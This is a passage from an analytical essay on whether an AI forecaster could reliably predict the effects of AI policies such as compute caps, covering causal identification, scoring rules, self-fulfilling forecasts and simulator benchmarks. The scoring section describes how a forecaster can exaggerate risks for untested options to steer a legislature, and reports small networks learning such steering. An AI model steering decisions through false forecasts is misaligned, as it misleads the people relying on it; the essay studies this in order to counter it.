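But the agent had to be able to intervene in the new system during the test, not just observe it. By analogy, a Predictor might learn from old experiments how to investigate a compute cap, but somebody would still have to try a cap. Most of the explanations it could read about AI policy would also come from witnesses who disagree with each other.

#### Time order

Another reply is that causes come before their effects, so Bengio and colleagues restrict the Predictor to causal models in which no later event causes an earlier one. This can eliminate many candidates. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) gives an example with three variables. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply the same pattern of correlations, but only the first is possible if A happened before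 B.

That example has no hidden variables. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) allows for them, and in that setting time order rules out some models but may leave more than one. In the cap example it rules out neither model, because both place the cap before the catastrophe. Dynomight makes the same point about a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. If the bet is on a dismissal next week and the price in six months, the later fall in price can't have caused the dismissal. But a board chair who dislikes Musk could still have caused both, by firing him and harming the company in other ways.

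#### A wide posterior

The Predictor could also keep both models and spread its belief between them. This is the most honest response to the objection, but the resulting forecast may depend almost entirely on the prior. Since the hidden-incident and harmful-cap models fit the records equally well, data never shift the odds between them:

| Starting odds, hidden incident : harmful cap | Risk with cap | Risk without cap |
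|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| 1 : 1 | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| 1 : 4 | 8.9% | 6.1% |

A two-bit difference in description length is enough for four-to-one odds, and it might favour the harmful-cap model, which has one fewer variable. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) states that when data fix only a range for an effect, the shape of the posterior inside that range can depend on the prior even with unlimited data. *Bayesian Inference and Partial Identification in Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2021) found that seemingly innocuous priors can make the posterior concentrate in surprising places, so it can be narrow even when the data don't determine the effect.

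A legislator might not notice the doubt anyway. With even odds, the Predictor would return 7.6 percent for the cap, and she could not tell from that number alone that it averages two contradictory theories. She should ask for the probability that the cap lowers the risk at all, which here is 50 percent. Asking whether the posterior probability lies between 7 and 8 percent would not help, because that question is about how accurately the Predictor has calculated it. The Predictor could be certain of the 7.6 percent and still give only even odds that the cap works.

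Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one correct causal model is among the candidates, and that a growing dataset eventually reveals everything observable facts can reveal about the causal model. Even then, the facts may not single out one model. For example, they note that data cannot distinguish a model in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds from one in which mass in pounds determines mass in kilograms. That ambiguity is harmless, but it would matter if the data could not settle whether caps cause catastrophes.

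The replies refute the broad claim that a system that only reads can learn nothing about causes, since people often learn from other people's experiments. The narrower objection still holds for an untried law if existing experiments don't provide evidence about its main mechanism. In that case, the Predictor's forecast can reflect this uncertainty, but reading more evidence of the same kind won't remove it.

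### Laws without precedent

*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites the economist James Heckman's distinction between evaluating a policy that occurred and forecasting the effect of one never observed. Forecasting the effect of a worldwide compute cap is the second, harder task. To forecast anything new, the Predictor needs a link between past and future. Its design provides one in Requirement 3.32, under which every future variable must have a past variable with the identical causal mechanism. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the laws of physics, which apply at all times and places.

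The requirement can hold for a law without precedent and still be of little use. Suppose an equation determines whether a developer moves abroad, with two inputs: whether taxes are high and whether there is a cap. Past records cover high and low taxes, but never a cap. An equation in which caps make no difference fits those records perfectly, and so does one in which every capped developer leaves. So even if future developers follow the same equation as past ones, the records can't be used to determine how a cap would affect them.

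Forecasting then depends on breaking the law into familiar parts. A cap raises costs like a tax, encourages smuggling like a trade embargo and requires inspections like an arms treaty. Mechanism sharing is most plausible at the level of these parts, although the Predictor still has to choose the right analogies and work out how the parts interact.

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. Suppose models trained below a proposed compute limit have caused a tenth of all AI incidents. The limit would reduce incidents by less than the other nine-tenths, because it would also make models below the limit more dangerous. The most ambitious developers, who had been working above the limit, would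 put their money and talent into getting the most out of the computing power they were still allowed.

This is consistent with Requirement 3.32, but it determines which mechanisms the requirement must apply to. The rule would change the relationship between computing power and incidents, but it might not change developers' desire to outdo their rivals or the way they respond to rules. A causal model has to describe those deeper mechanisms and include the rule among their inputs. If the Predictor learned only the relationship between computing power and incidents, its forecasts would rely on a mechanism that no longer held.

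Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Lindé argued in 2001 that a standard test could not detect the problem in small samples, but Rudebusch found in 2005 that the problem had only modest importance for models of monetary policy. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) argues that Lucas overstated the case, because economists can sometimes use policy shocks from outside the system to identify the relationships.

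The size of the change also matters, and past data are probably least reliable for the legislator's boldest options. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that small interventions can escape the critique because the public would take a long time to notice them. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) distinguishes between what people see as a disturbance within a stable regime and a change that alters how they make decisions. Slightly stricter reporting rules might pass as a disturbance. An open-ended pause on building more capable AI would not, because developers, investors and rival governments would revise their plans.

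Relationships that held in the past can break down for reasons other than regulation. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) lists technological breakthroughs, institutional adjustments and cultural changes. In AI, a forecaster has to expect breakthroughs even if no regulation passes.

### Specifying the intervention

The expression do(pause) does not specify the kind of pause, which could be a worldwide halt with inspections or a voluntary promise by companies in one country. Suppose there is no confounding, and the risk is 3 percent under an inspected worldwide pause and 9 percent under a voluntary national one. If three-quarters of the pauses that governments are likely to adopt are inspected and the rest are voluntary, the forecast conditional on a pause is 4.5 percent.

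The interventional question has no single answer. The conditional forecast weights each kind of pause by how likely politics is to produce it. The do-operation deletes the equation through which politics determines whether there is a pause, and nothing in the expression supplies other weights, so any figure between 3 and 9 percent could be defended. As with the vaguely worded cap, the Predictor could only average over what the user might have meant. The legislator has to specify at least which activities must stop, for how long, which countries take part, and how inspectors would detect and punish violations.

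She also has to decide whether the intervention sets the law or the behaviour the law is meant to produce. A hard intervention forces a variable to a value and cuts off its usual causes. A soft one shifts the variable while those causes keep operating. In Yang and colleagues' crystal experiments, for example, each setting moved a property's baseline, but the other properties still influenced it. The expression do(no training run exceeds the limit) is hard and assumes perfect compliance. Passing a law is usually a soft intervention on training runs, because developers still respond to profits, rivals and the chance of getting caught. If one in five developers ignores the cap, a forecast for do(the cap is law) has to include their training runs.

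The alarm that gets a cap passed may also be what makes governments enforce it, which complicates the forecast further. In the opening example, the cap works equally well with or without an incident. If governments enforced it only after an incident, the risk without one would stay at 4 percent, the interventional forecast under the cap would be 6.4 percent instead of 5.3, and the cap's benefit would shrink from 3.5 to 2.4 percentage points. A bill that specified its own inspectors and budget would make the forecast less dependent on the public mood.

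## Scoring forecasts for policies that are never adopted

Weather forecasters earn trust because anyone can compare their forecasts with the weather. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the legislature adopts the compute cap after reading that the risk of catastrophe is 5.3 percent with the cap and 8.8 percent without it. If no catastrophe follows, the forecast for the cap scores 0.053², or about 0.003. If one does follow, it scores 0.947², or about 0.897. A forecaster who reports f when the true probability is p has an expected score of

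p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term on the right is zero only if f equals p, so an honest report gets the best expected score. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. If p is 5.3 percent, an honest report has an expected score of 0.050, and reporting 8.8 percent instead would add about 0.001.

Nobody can score the forecast for no cap, because the cap was adopted. A rival forecaster who also gave 5.3 percent with the cap but gave 4 percent without it would get the same score, even though someone relying on the rival's forecasts would vote the opposite way.

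### How scoring can reward a false forecast

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways for a set of forecasts to be correct. The set is observationally correct if it is right about every policy that still has some chance of adoption once the forecasts are published, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the policies that have no chance. In the paper's example, a forecaster finds traffic on Route A hard to predict, and so announces a terrible jam there. All the drivers take Route B, where the forecast is accurate, so nobody discovers that the warning about Route A was false.

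The same trick works on a legislature. Say the true risk is 9 percent with no new rule and 7 percent under a development pause, and that legislators will accept the pause's economic cost only if it cuts the risk by at least five points. These are the forecaster's options:

| Report | Risk with no new rule | Risk under the pause | Legislature's decision | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
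| Honest | 9% | 7% | No pause | 0.082 |
| Exaggerated | 15% | 7% | Pause | 0.065 |

The exaggerated report gets the better score because the false 15 percent figure is never tested. The forecast for the pause is exactly right, but the legislature has still made the wrong choice by its own standard.

The motive comes from p(1 − p), the part of the score that remains even when the forecast is honest. It is largest when p is 50 percent and shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. A weather forecaster cannot change the weather to reduce it, but a policy adviser can reduce it by steering the legislature towards a more predictable future. As long as every risk is below 50 percent, the more predictable future is also the safer one, so this adviser would tend to oversell safety measures. But a future in which harm is nearly certain also scores well. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules*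 that, in the extreme case, a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

A better scoring rule would not solve the problem. Hudson builds on a 2010 theorem by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm about a decision-maker who consults one forecaster and always takes the option that looks best. The theorem shows that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that she chooses her best option and that the forecast for that option is honest.

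Boeken and colleagues proved a broader result that also covers decisions made partly by chance. If some outcomes are easier to forecast than others, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts for every way in which forecasts might influence the choice. Even the forecast for the adopted policy may be false. A talk on this work, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026), gives an example with two options whose true probabilities are 50 and 25 percent. Any report close to the truth leads the decision-maker to choose the 50 percent option, which is harder to forecast. An honest forecaster then gets an expected score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who reports 40 percent for both options leads the decision-maker to the easier one and gets 0.21, despite being wrong about both.

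### Ways to restore honesty

One fix is to leave the final choice partly to chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) showed in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a market of forecasters has the right incentives only if every option has some chance of selection. The organiser then divides each score by the probability that the chosen option would be selected. If the legislature follows the forecasts 95 percent of the time and does the opposite 5 percent of the time, a score from the unlikely option is multiplied by 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the expected score is the same as if both options had been tried and scored. The forecaster would gain nothing by swaying the vote on the pause, and the false 15 percent would worsen the expected score by 0.0036.

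Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be graded.

The drawback is that the legislature must sometimes do what it believes is wrong, and might end up with the worst option on the list. The method would need both the lottery described earlier, which rejects 5 percent of approved changes, and a second lottery that enacts 5 percent of the bills the legislature voted down. A smaller probability makes the commitment easier to accept but the scores more variable, a trade-off that *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also notes. At 5 percent, a forecaster who honestly gave a 9 percent risk of catastrophe for the unlikely option would get a score of nearly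 17 if that option was drawn and a catastrophe followed.

Another fix is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that the schemes that work amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the client's project, so the forecaster earns more when the client chooses well. But such a scheme can reliably elicit only the expected value of the recommended action, because rewarding accuracy about anything else would give the forecaster a reason to recommend actions with predictable results. If the legislator cared only about catastrophe, that expected value would reveal the risk. She also cares about growth, medicine and defence, so someone would have to specify how much of each is worth a percentage point of risk. She would still learn nothing reliable about the policies she rejected.

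Boeken and colleagues improve on this by adding a small bonus for accuracy, which also makes the forecast for the chosen policy honest. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two options, so the legislator would need to know roughly how much the policies differed in value before asking for forecasts. A more basic objection to using this method with an AI forecaster is that rewarding it according to results gives it a stake in them, which the Scientist AI is designed not to have.

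Hudson's own solution is to make forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the legislature to an easy question, because its rivals are scored on the same question. Suppose a second forecaster honestly reports 9 and 7 percent in the pause example, and the legislature believes the more favourable forecast for each policy. It then uses the 9 percent rather than the 15 percent and rejects the pause, and the forecaster who said 15 percent scores 0.0036 lower than the rival on average. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can avoid the 2010 theorem, and concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

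Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on the ordinary score learned to steer. They became very accurate about the action the user took but less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. Competition also removed steering that a network had already learned. When the two competing predictions differed slightly, it did this faster than removing the reward for steering did.

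The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. It also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about policies that the legislature rejects, since they have reason to avoid drastic lies but not modest ones. Two copies of the Predictor would also make poor competitors, because they would share a prior and a dataset, and neither would be penalized for an error that both made.

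### A Predictor that nobody scores

Consequence-invariance would keep these incentives out of the Predictor's training. This is a real advantage over a paid forecaster.

LawZero's rule may not remove every source of steering. Hudson lists several ways that steering could develop without anyone training for it. For example, a model might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score, or economic competition might favour systems whose forecasts come true. The rule binds the developer, but not a government that buys the forecasts. If a government bought from several companies and kept renewing the contract with the best record, it would be selecting on consequences, even if it didn't mean to.

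The impossibility results are about incentives, but they arise because no one can observe the effects of a policy that the legislature rejected. This is just as much a problem for an outside examiner, because no later event would confirm or refute the Predictor's figure for that policy, however honest the Predictor was.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In performative prediction, a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of social distancing in the Covid-19 pandemic. In Boeken's talk, the chance of many infections is 80 percent without distancing and 25 percent with it, and the authorities order distancing if the forecast is above 50 percent. No single number is correct once the authorities have read it, because a forecast of 80 percent triggers the order and brings the chance down to 25 percent, while a forecast of 25 percent triggers no order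 and leaves the chance at 80 percent.

The solution is to forecast each policy separately. The forecast "80 percent without distancing, 25 percent with it" is right whatever the authorities decide. But this works only if the forecast affects infections solely through the distancing order. If people read the 80 percent figure and stay at home out of fear, that figure becomes wrong too. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a forecaster knows only which variables influence which, a correct set of forecasts is guaranteed to exist if and only if the policy blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

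The policy also has to be specific. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The prediction for a restaurant can still influence what she orders there. Similarly, a forecast for "a compute cap" can influence the limit and the inspections that end up in the bill.

AI laboratories' reactions to a published forecast could also make it wrong. Suppose that publishing a forecast below 7 percent for the risk under the cap would convince everyone that the cap was going to pass. Laboratories would then rush to finish their largest training runs before it took effect, and the risk under the cap would be 8 percent. If the forecast were 7 percent or higher, nobody would expect a cap, and the risk if one passed anyway would be 5.3 percent. Any forecast below 7 percent would therefore be too low and any other forecast too high, so no published figure could be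 correct, even though the forecast already assumes that the cap passes.

The predictor can again give an answer if the question also specifies whether laboratories rush. The risk is 5.3 percent under a cap without a rush and 8 percent under a cap with one, and both figures stay correct after publication. The legislator can also use them when drafting the bill, since a cap that took effect on the day it was announced would leave laboratories no time to rush.

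#### LawZero's consistency condition

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues has a test for forecasts of this kind. A released figure q should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(the system releases q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability for the statement y in the context x. In words, the Predictor should still give the same figure after taking into account what publishing it would do.

If laboratories respond gradually, the test may have a clear solution. Suppose the true risk under the cap rises by half a percentage point for each point by which the published risk falls, because more laboratories rush. If publishing 8 percent leads to a true risk of 5 percent, and publishing 5 percent leads to 6.5 percent, then publishing 6 percent leads to a true risk of 6 percent, so the system should publish 6 percent.

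In the abrupt case no figure passes, so the software around the Predictor may release the one that comes closest. To one decimal place, that figure is 6.9 percent. Releasing it starts a rush, and the forecast is wrong by 1.1 points. A legislator would be better off with the two separate figures, one for a cap with a rush and one for a cap without.

More than one forecast can also be self-consistent. For example, an international cap might work only if most countries join. Forecasting a 4 percent risk might persuade them to join, making the forecast true, while forecasting 9 percent might keep them out and make that forecast true instead. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would prefer either the highest or the lowest of the self-consistent figures, regardless of the consequences. LawZero instead leaves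 the choice to the surrounding software, under explicit criteria that outsiders can audit. This is more open, but whoever writes the criteria then makes a choice about the treaty that the legislature never delegated.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes removing the choice by reporting a set of probabilities. The system would report the smallest set for which, if readers adopt any part of it and act on that part, the resulting probability still lies inside the set. Under a mild assumption, the answer to a simple question is an interval. One end is the probability if the system reports nothing, and the other is a self-consistent forecast. If publication has no effect, the interval shrinks to a single number. The smallest set may leave out some self-consistent forecasts, so Heitzig also offers a variant that includes them all. That variant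 would be more useful for the international cap, because it would show the legislator that the outcome depends on what other countries expect.

#### Whether the system forecasts a world without itself

Critics have objected that the Scientist AI would make predictions about a world in which it does not exist. The objection applies to one option in the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. Under that assumption, the AI has no chance to steer events through its answer. But as Heitzig points out, anyone reading the answer knows the assumption is false.

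An experiment in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) shows how much an outcome can change when people see the forecast. A system learned to predict the profits of fictional companies only from cases in which its forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error in those cases fell to zero. When investors did see the forecast, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 100 would therefore get a forecast of 100 and earn 130. The self-consistent forecast, which would have matched the profit after investors saw it, was 175.

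*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that it is not enough to assume the forecast is never given, because forecasts also affect the world indirectly, through other AI systems. It proposes imagining a world with no powerful AI. That could be sensible for a question about crop yields, but it would remove the subject of a forecast about AI regulation.

Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that the Predictor can model a released answer as an intervention. It can therefore describe a world that includes its own forecasts, so the objection does not apply to this version of the design. The earlier option may still be useful as a check, since the legislator could compare the forecasts with and without publication to see how much the announcement itself matters.

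### How many worlds a test would need

Forecasts about catastrophes would be hard to check even if a legislature chose policies by lottery. To find out whether the risk is really 5.3 percent with the cap and 8.8 percent without it, an examiner would need many independent worlds, some with a cap and some without. A standard formula gives the number of worlds for each policy:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

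The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of this size at 80 percent. With risks of 5.3 and 8.8 percent, n is roughly 835 worlds per policy, or 1,670 in all. In the earlier example, where all three causal models started with equal weights, the risks were 8.5 and 8.8 percent, and detecting that difference would take about 138,000 worlds per policy.

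A single observed outcome provides very little evidence about the true risk. Suppose the cap passes, and the legislator thinks the risk of a catastrophe over the next decade is equally likely to be 5.3 or 8.8 percent. A decade without a catastrophe should move her from 50–50 to about 51–49 in favor of the lower estimate.

Boeken and colleagues have another scoring method that removes the part of the score that depends on how predictable the outcome is, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision. It can give forecasters the right incentive without hundreds of cases, but it needs at least two outcomes for each policy that is adopted, and a worldwide pause would provide only one.

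### Partial checks

A cap affects some things that happen sooner and more often than catastrophes. The Predictor could forecast how many large training runs move abroad within a year, or how many developers report a serious incident. If a licence cut the share of developers with an incident in a given year from 50 to 30 percent, an examiner could detect this with about 90 developers under the licence and 90 without it. *Proxy Forecasting* goes further and scores forecasts of observable stand-ins for each option's consequences, so the decision-maker can simply choose the best option. Reciprocal scoring is a related method that scores forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

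These checks test only part of the argument, because there are no records of incidents leading to catastrophe. A Predictor might forecast incidents very well and still be wrong about how they lead to catastrophe.

Examiners can also look for contradictions. For example, the risk of a catastrophe by 2035 can't be lower than the risk of one by 2030. In the example with the alarming incident, the cap had a 31 percent chance of passing, and the risk of a catastrophe was 9.8 percent if it passed and 5.4 percent if it didn't. The unconditional forecast must be 0.31 × 9.8 + 0.69 × 5.4, or about 6.8 percent. If the Predictor gave 5 percent instead, the examiner would know, without waiting ten years, that at least one of its figures was wrong.

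Errors in interventional forecasts are much harder to detect by checking consistency. In that example, 3.0 percent of all futures contain both a cap and a catastrophe, and imposing a cap everywhere would not change them. In the 69 percent of futures that would otherwise have no cap, imposing one could in principle lead to a catastrophe in none of them or in all of them. Any interventional forecast for the cap between 3.0 and 72.0 percent is therefore consistent with the other figures. The range for an interventional forecast without a cap is 3.7 to 34.7 percent. These ranges overlap so much that a Predictor could forecast a lower risk for either option and still pass the consistency check.

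We would also learn less from the Predictor passing a consistency check than from most forecasters passing one, because its training consists largely of removing inconsistencies. The hidden-incident and harmful-cap models from the earlier example would both pass.

Sealed forecasts deal with some of the remaining problems. Before a vote, the operator would record the Predictor's forecast for every option and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that nobody could later change or remove a forecast undetected. After the outcome was known, examiners would open the file and score the forecast for the option that had passed. The assumption that nobody reads the answer, which is usually false, would be true here, so the forecasts could not have influenced the vote or started a rush.

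A forecast that stays sealed until after the vote is useless to the people voting. The company-profit experiment suggests a compromise of erasing or sealing a few randomly chosen answers and releasing the rest. If many states or cities were considering similar licence laws, the Predictor could forecast the effects of both adopting and rejecting the law in each place, with a random tenth of the forecasts sealed. Some places would adopt the law and others would reject it, so examiners could score forecasts for both options. But places that adopt a licence may differ from those that reject it, so the results would test conditional forecasts more directly than interventional ones. An examiner could score both forecasts for the same place only in a simulated world, where its history can be run twice.

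## Experiments in simulated worlds

A simulator can show what would have happened under the choice that wasn't made. An examiner runs a simulated country up to the day of a vote on a policy, saves its complete state, and runs copies forward with and without the policy. Each run uses different random numbers, so the copies show a range of possible futures. If a disaster happens in 53 of 1,000 runs with the policy and 88 of 1,000 without it, the examiner can estimate both risks to within about two percentage points and score a forecaster's prediction of each.

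Testing in simulated worlds removes several of the problems with scoring. The examiner runs both the option that the legislature chooses and the one it rejects, so a false forecast about the rejected option can be detected. The examiner also knows the true probability q, so the score can penalize a forecast f only for its own error, (f − q)², and not for how unpredictable the outcome was. Simulations can also take little computing time. Micropolis, an open-source release of the 1989 city-building game SimCity, can run ten years of a city's history in 0.11 seconds, so it could produce the 1,670 worlds needed to distinguish 5.3 from 8.8 percent in about three minutes.

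The idea dates to at least 2017, when the US intelligence research agency IARPA proposed scoring counterfactual forecasts by rerunning games of Civilization. The Forecasting Research Institute built a test of this kind for language models, ForecastBench-Sim, and published two versions in 2026.

### Changing one thing in a strategy game

The June pilot in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization in which computer-controlled nations compete for land, cities and technology. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen later. To create an intervention, the researchers copied the saved game, either switched a nation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and continued the game.

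Nine models forecast the same outcomes with and without being told about the change. For all nine, the informed forecast was closer to what happened in the altered game, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

To test whether any added condition would make a model revise its forecasts, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. Under the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by answering 50 percent to everything. The model therefore did respond to the content of the condition, but the worse forecasts and the small gains make the pilot weak evidence of causal skill. The researchers also played each altered game forward only once, so luck affected the scores, and they present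 the interventions as a demonstration.

### A vaccination campaign with known effects

The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 models and three simulators, and usually replays each saved state 1,000 times. Its intervention test uses Starsim, a disease simulator that tracks people individually. Each simulated region has 5,000 people, who meet about six others a day and, once infected, stay infectious for ten days on average. The four epidemics differ only in how easily the disease spreads, with one case at the start infecting an average of 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 or 3.9 others.

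The models received these parameters, the case counts up to day 20, and one sentence stating that on day 21, 25, 50 or 90 percent of the population would get a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95 percent. They then forecast five percentiles for the number of new infections by day 40 or day 60. Four epidemics, three coverage levels and two dates make 24 items.

The simulator shows what each campaign really does. These are the median numbers of new infections by day 60 in the slowest and fastest epidemics:

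| Epidemic | No vaccine | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest (1.8) | 2,824 | 1,383 | 494 | 55 |
| Fastest (3.9) | 866 | 656 | 450 | 139 |

Vaccinating half the population lowers the median number of infections by 2,330 in the slowest epidemic but by only 416 in the fastest, where 3,994 people have already caught the disease by day 20. A forecaster who had learned only that vaccines work would miss this difference.

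More capable models forecast better. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks, was 0.67, with a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 0.85. The correlation covers 23 models and excludes another that left three items unanswered. All 23 beat a baseline that left out the vaccine and projected the same epidemic growth as in the other three regions. The models' errors ranged from 0.18 to 1.82, compared with 2.86 for the baseline.

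A model could beat that baseline just by forecasting epidemics well. A better check compares a model's forecast for the vaccinated region with its own forecast for the same region without a vaccine. The forecast that included the vaccine was closer to the truth for 22 of the 23 models, so nearly all of them made some use of the information about the campaign.

Even so, as Lee and colleagues point out, the scores do not separately measure how well a model forecasts the vaccine's effect. In the slowest epidemic, 25 percent coverage lowers the median by 1,441 infections. A model whose medians are 300 too high both with and without the vaccine would get this effect exactly right. A second model that is 300 too high without the vaccine and correct with it would overstate the effect by 300. The second model would get the better score for the vaccinated region, but the first would be more useful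 to someone deciding whether to pay for the vaccination campaign.

#### A textbook model as competitor

For the same epidemics without a vaccine, the researchers compared the 24 models with a standard textbook calculation. It divides the population into people who can still catch the disease (S), people who are infectious (I) and people who have recovered, and follows two equations:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

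dI/dt = βSI/N − I/10

Here N is the number of residents (5,000), β is six daily contacts times the chance of transmission per contact, and 10 is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The report that the models read contains every number needed. The calculation's results differed from the true median by 2 to 12 percent on every item, and only 7 of the 24 models beat it, even though it gives a single number and no range.

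This is encouraging for the Scientist AI's reliance on explicit causal models. Most of the language models evidently did not work through the right equations accurately, though the report contained everything they needed. But epidemiologists settled on these equations long ago and tested them on real diseases, and no equations as well established and tested link a compute cap to the risk of a catastrophe.

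The researchers also limited the models' reasoning by requesting the lowest setting each model supported or a small fixed budget. Eight models produced no recorded reasoning in the disease test. An earlier run at the default settings had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.65 at the low settings, when both were scored against an older version of the true answers. The two runs differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning helps. These results don't establish the limit of what current models can do, especially if they could also run code.

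### Learning a fact about the future

The Freeciv part of the November version tests conditional forecasts. The researchers played eight games to turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times. A model first forecast a later event, such as whether two nations would be at war at turn 120. The researchers then gave it one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a nation had lost three cities, and it forecast the event again. The true answer is how often the event happened in the continuations where that fact was true. This is P(Y | A) and not P(Y | do(A)), because nobody intervened to take the cities away.

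When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, but they were much worse at judging how far to move them. The average revision was 17 percentage points, while the facts shifted the true probabilities by an average of only 7. Learning the fact barely changed average accuracy, and only 7 of the 24 models improved. The updates reduced accuracy most when the fact concerned the quantity being forecast, for example when a model learned that a nation had lost three cities and then had to forecast its number of cities.

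A forecaster with this pattern of errors could correctly say that a development pause helps and still mislead a legislator who needs the pause to cut the risk by at least five points.

No model beat the base rate, which is how often similar events happened in the other seven games. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models had no data from those games. A forecaster who gave the true probability from before the fact came out, ignoring the fact itself, would have had an average squared error of 0.015. The models averaged 0.119, so most of their error came from poor estimates of how the game usually goes.

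The experiments can't establish that language models handle interventions better than observations, because the interventions were in a simple disease model with its rules given in the prompt, and the observations were in a complicated game. Neither version of ForecastBench-Sim scores both kinds of forecast about the same event in the same world. That would be the most useful experiment for AI policy, because it would show whether a model confuses the effects of a law with what the law's passage reveals about the world.

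### Rare events

Real catastrophes are too rare to provide many test questions, but a simulator can produce plenty of rare events. The researchers ran 15 cities without a mayor in the city simulator Micropolis and asked models to forecast earthquakes, nuclear meltdowns, monster attacks and other developments over the next three to ten years. On the 940 questions where the true probability was above zero but no more than 5 percent, the true probability averaged 1.5 percent. All 24 models overestimated it, with average forecasts ranging from 5 to 30 percent, although the more capable models did so by less.

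The Brier score hardly notices such errors. A forecast of 5 percent for a 1 percent risk costs only 0.0016, the same as a forecast of 45 percent for a 41 percent risk. The researchers therefore scored rare events with a logarithmic rule, which charges a forecast

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

Under this rule, the fivefold exaggeration costs nearly eight times as much as the error in the middle of the scale.

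Some of the overestimation comes from how the researchers selected the questions. They picked these events because the true probabilities were low, and any forecaster who can't tell exactly which events are rare will tend to give forecasts that are too high for such a set. The same forecaster should give forecasts that are too low for nearly certain events, as the models did in Freeciv. The models' average forecast in that game was 21 percent for events with an average probability of 2 percent and 31 percent for events with an average probability of 50 percent, so they barely distinguished between the two groups.

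If a model gives similar answers for very different risks, the real differences between policies will shrink or disappear in its forecasts. For catastrophe forecasts, this is worse than a constant exaggeration, which would leave the ranking of the policies unchanged. A legislator who got a 12 percent risk of catastrophe under one policy and 11 percent under another from such a model would learn very little about either.

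Correcting the bias afterwards would also be difficult, because its size depends on how the user asks. In a trial with eight models in Micropolis, the average overestimate was 15 points when each prompt contained one question and 7 points when it contained 50. GPT-5 Mini answered about a quarter of the single questions with exactly 0.65, which was the example number in the instructions. A correction calculated from long lists of questions would therefore be wrong for a legislator who asked only one question.

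The models erred in the opposite direction on quantities that grow, forecasting values that were too low. The true value should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but in Freeciv it exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56 percent of the time when they forecast 150 turns ahead. A model could therefore overestimate the chance of a named disaster and still underestimate how far a trend might go, such as growth in the number of AI agents in use.

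### From simulated worlds to politics

To see whether such errors occur outside games, the researchers gave models historical records of measles in US states between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, the real case count exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82 percent of the time. The same error appeared in the games, which is some evidence that simulators reveal real weaknesses. But the researchers chose sizeable outbreaks and started the forecasts before the peak, which would make almost any cautious forecast look too low.

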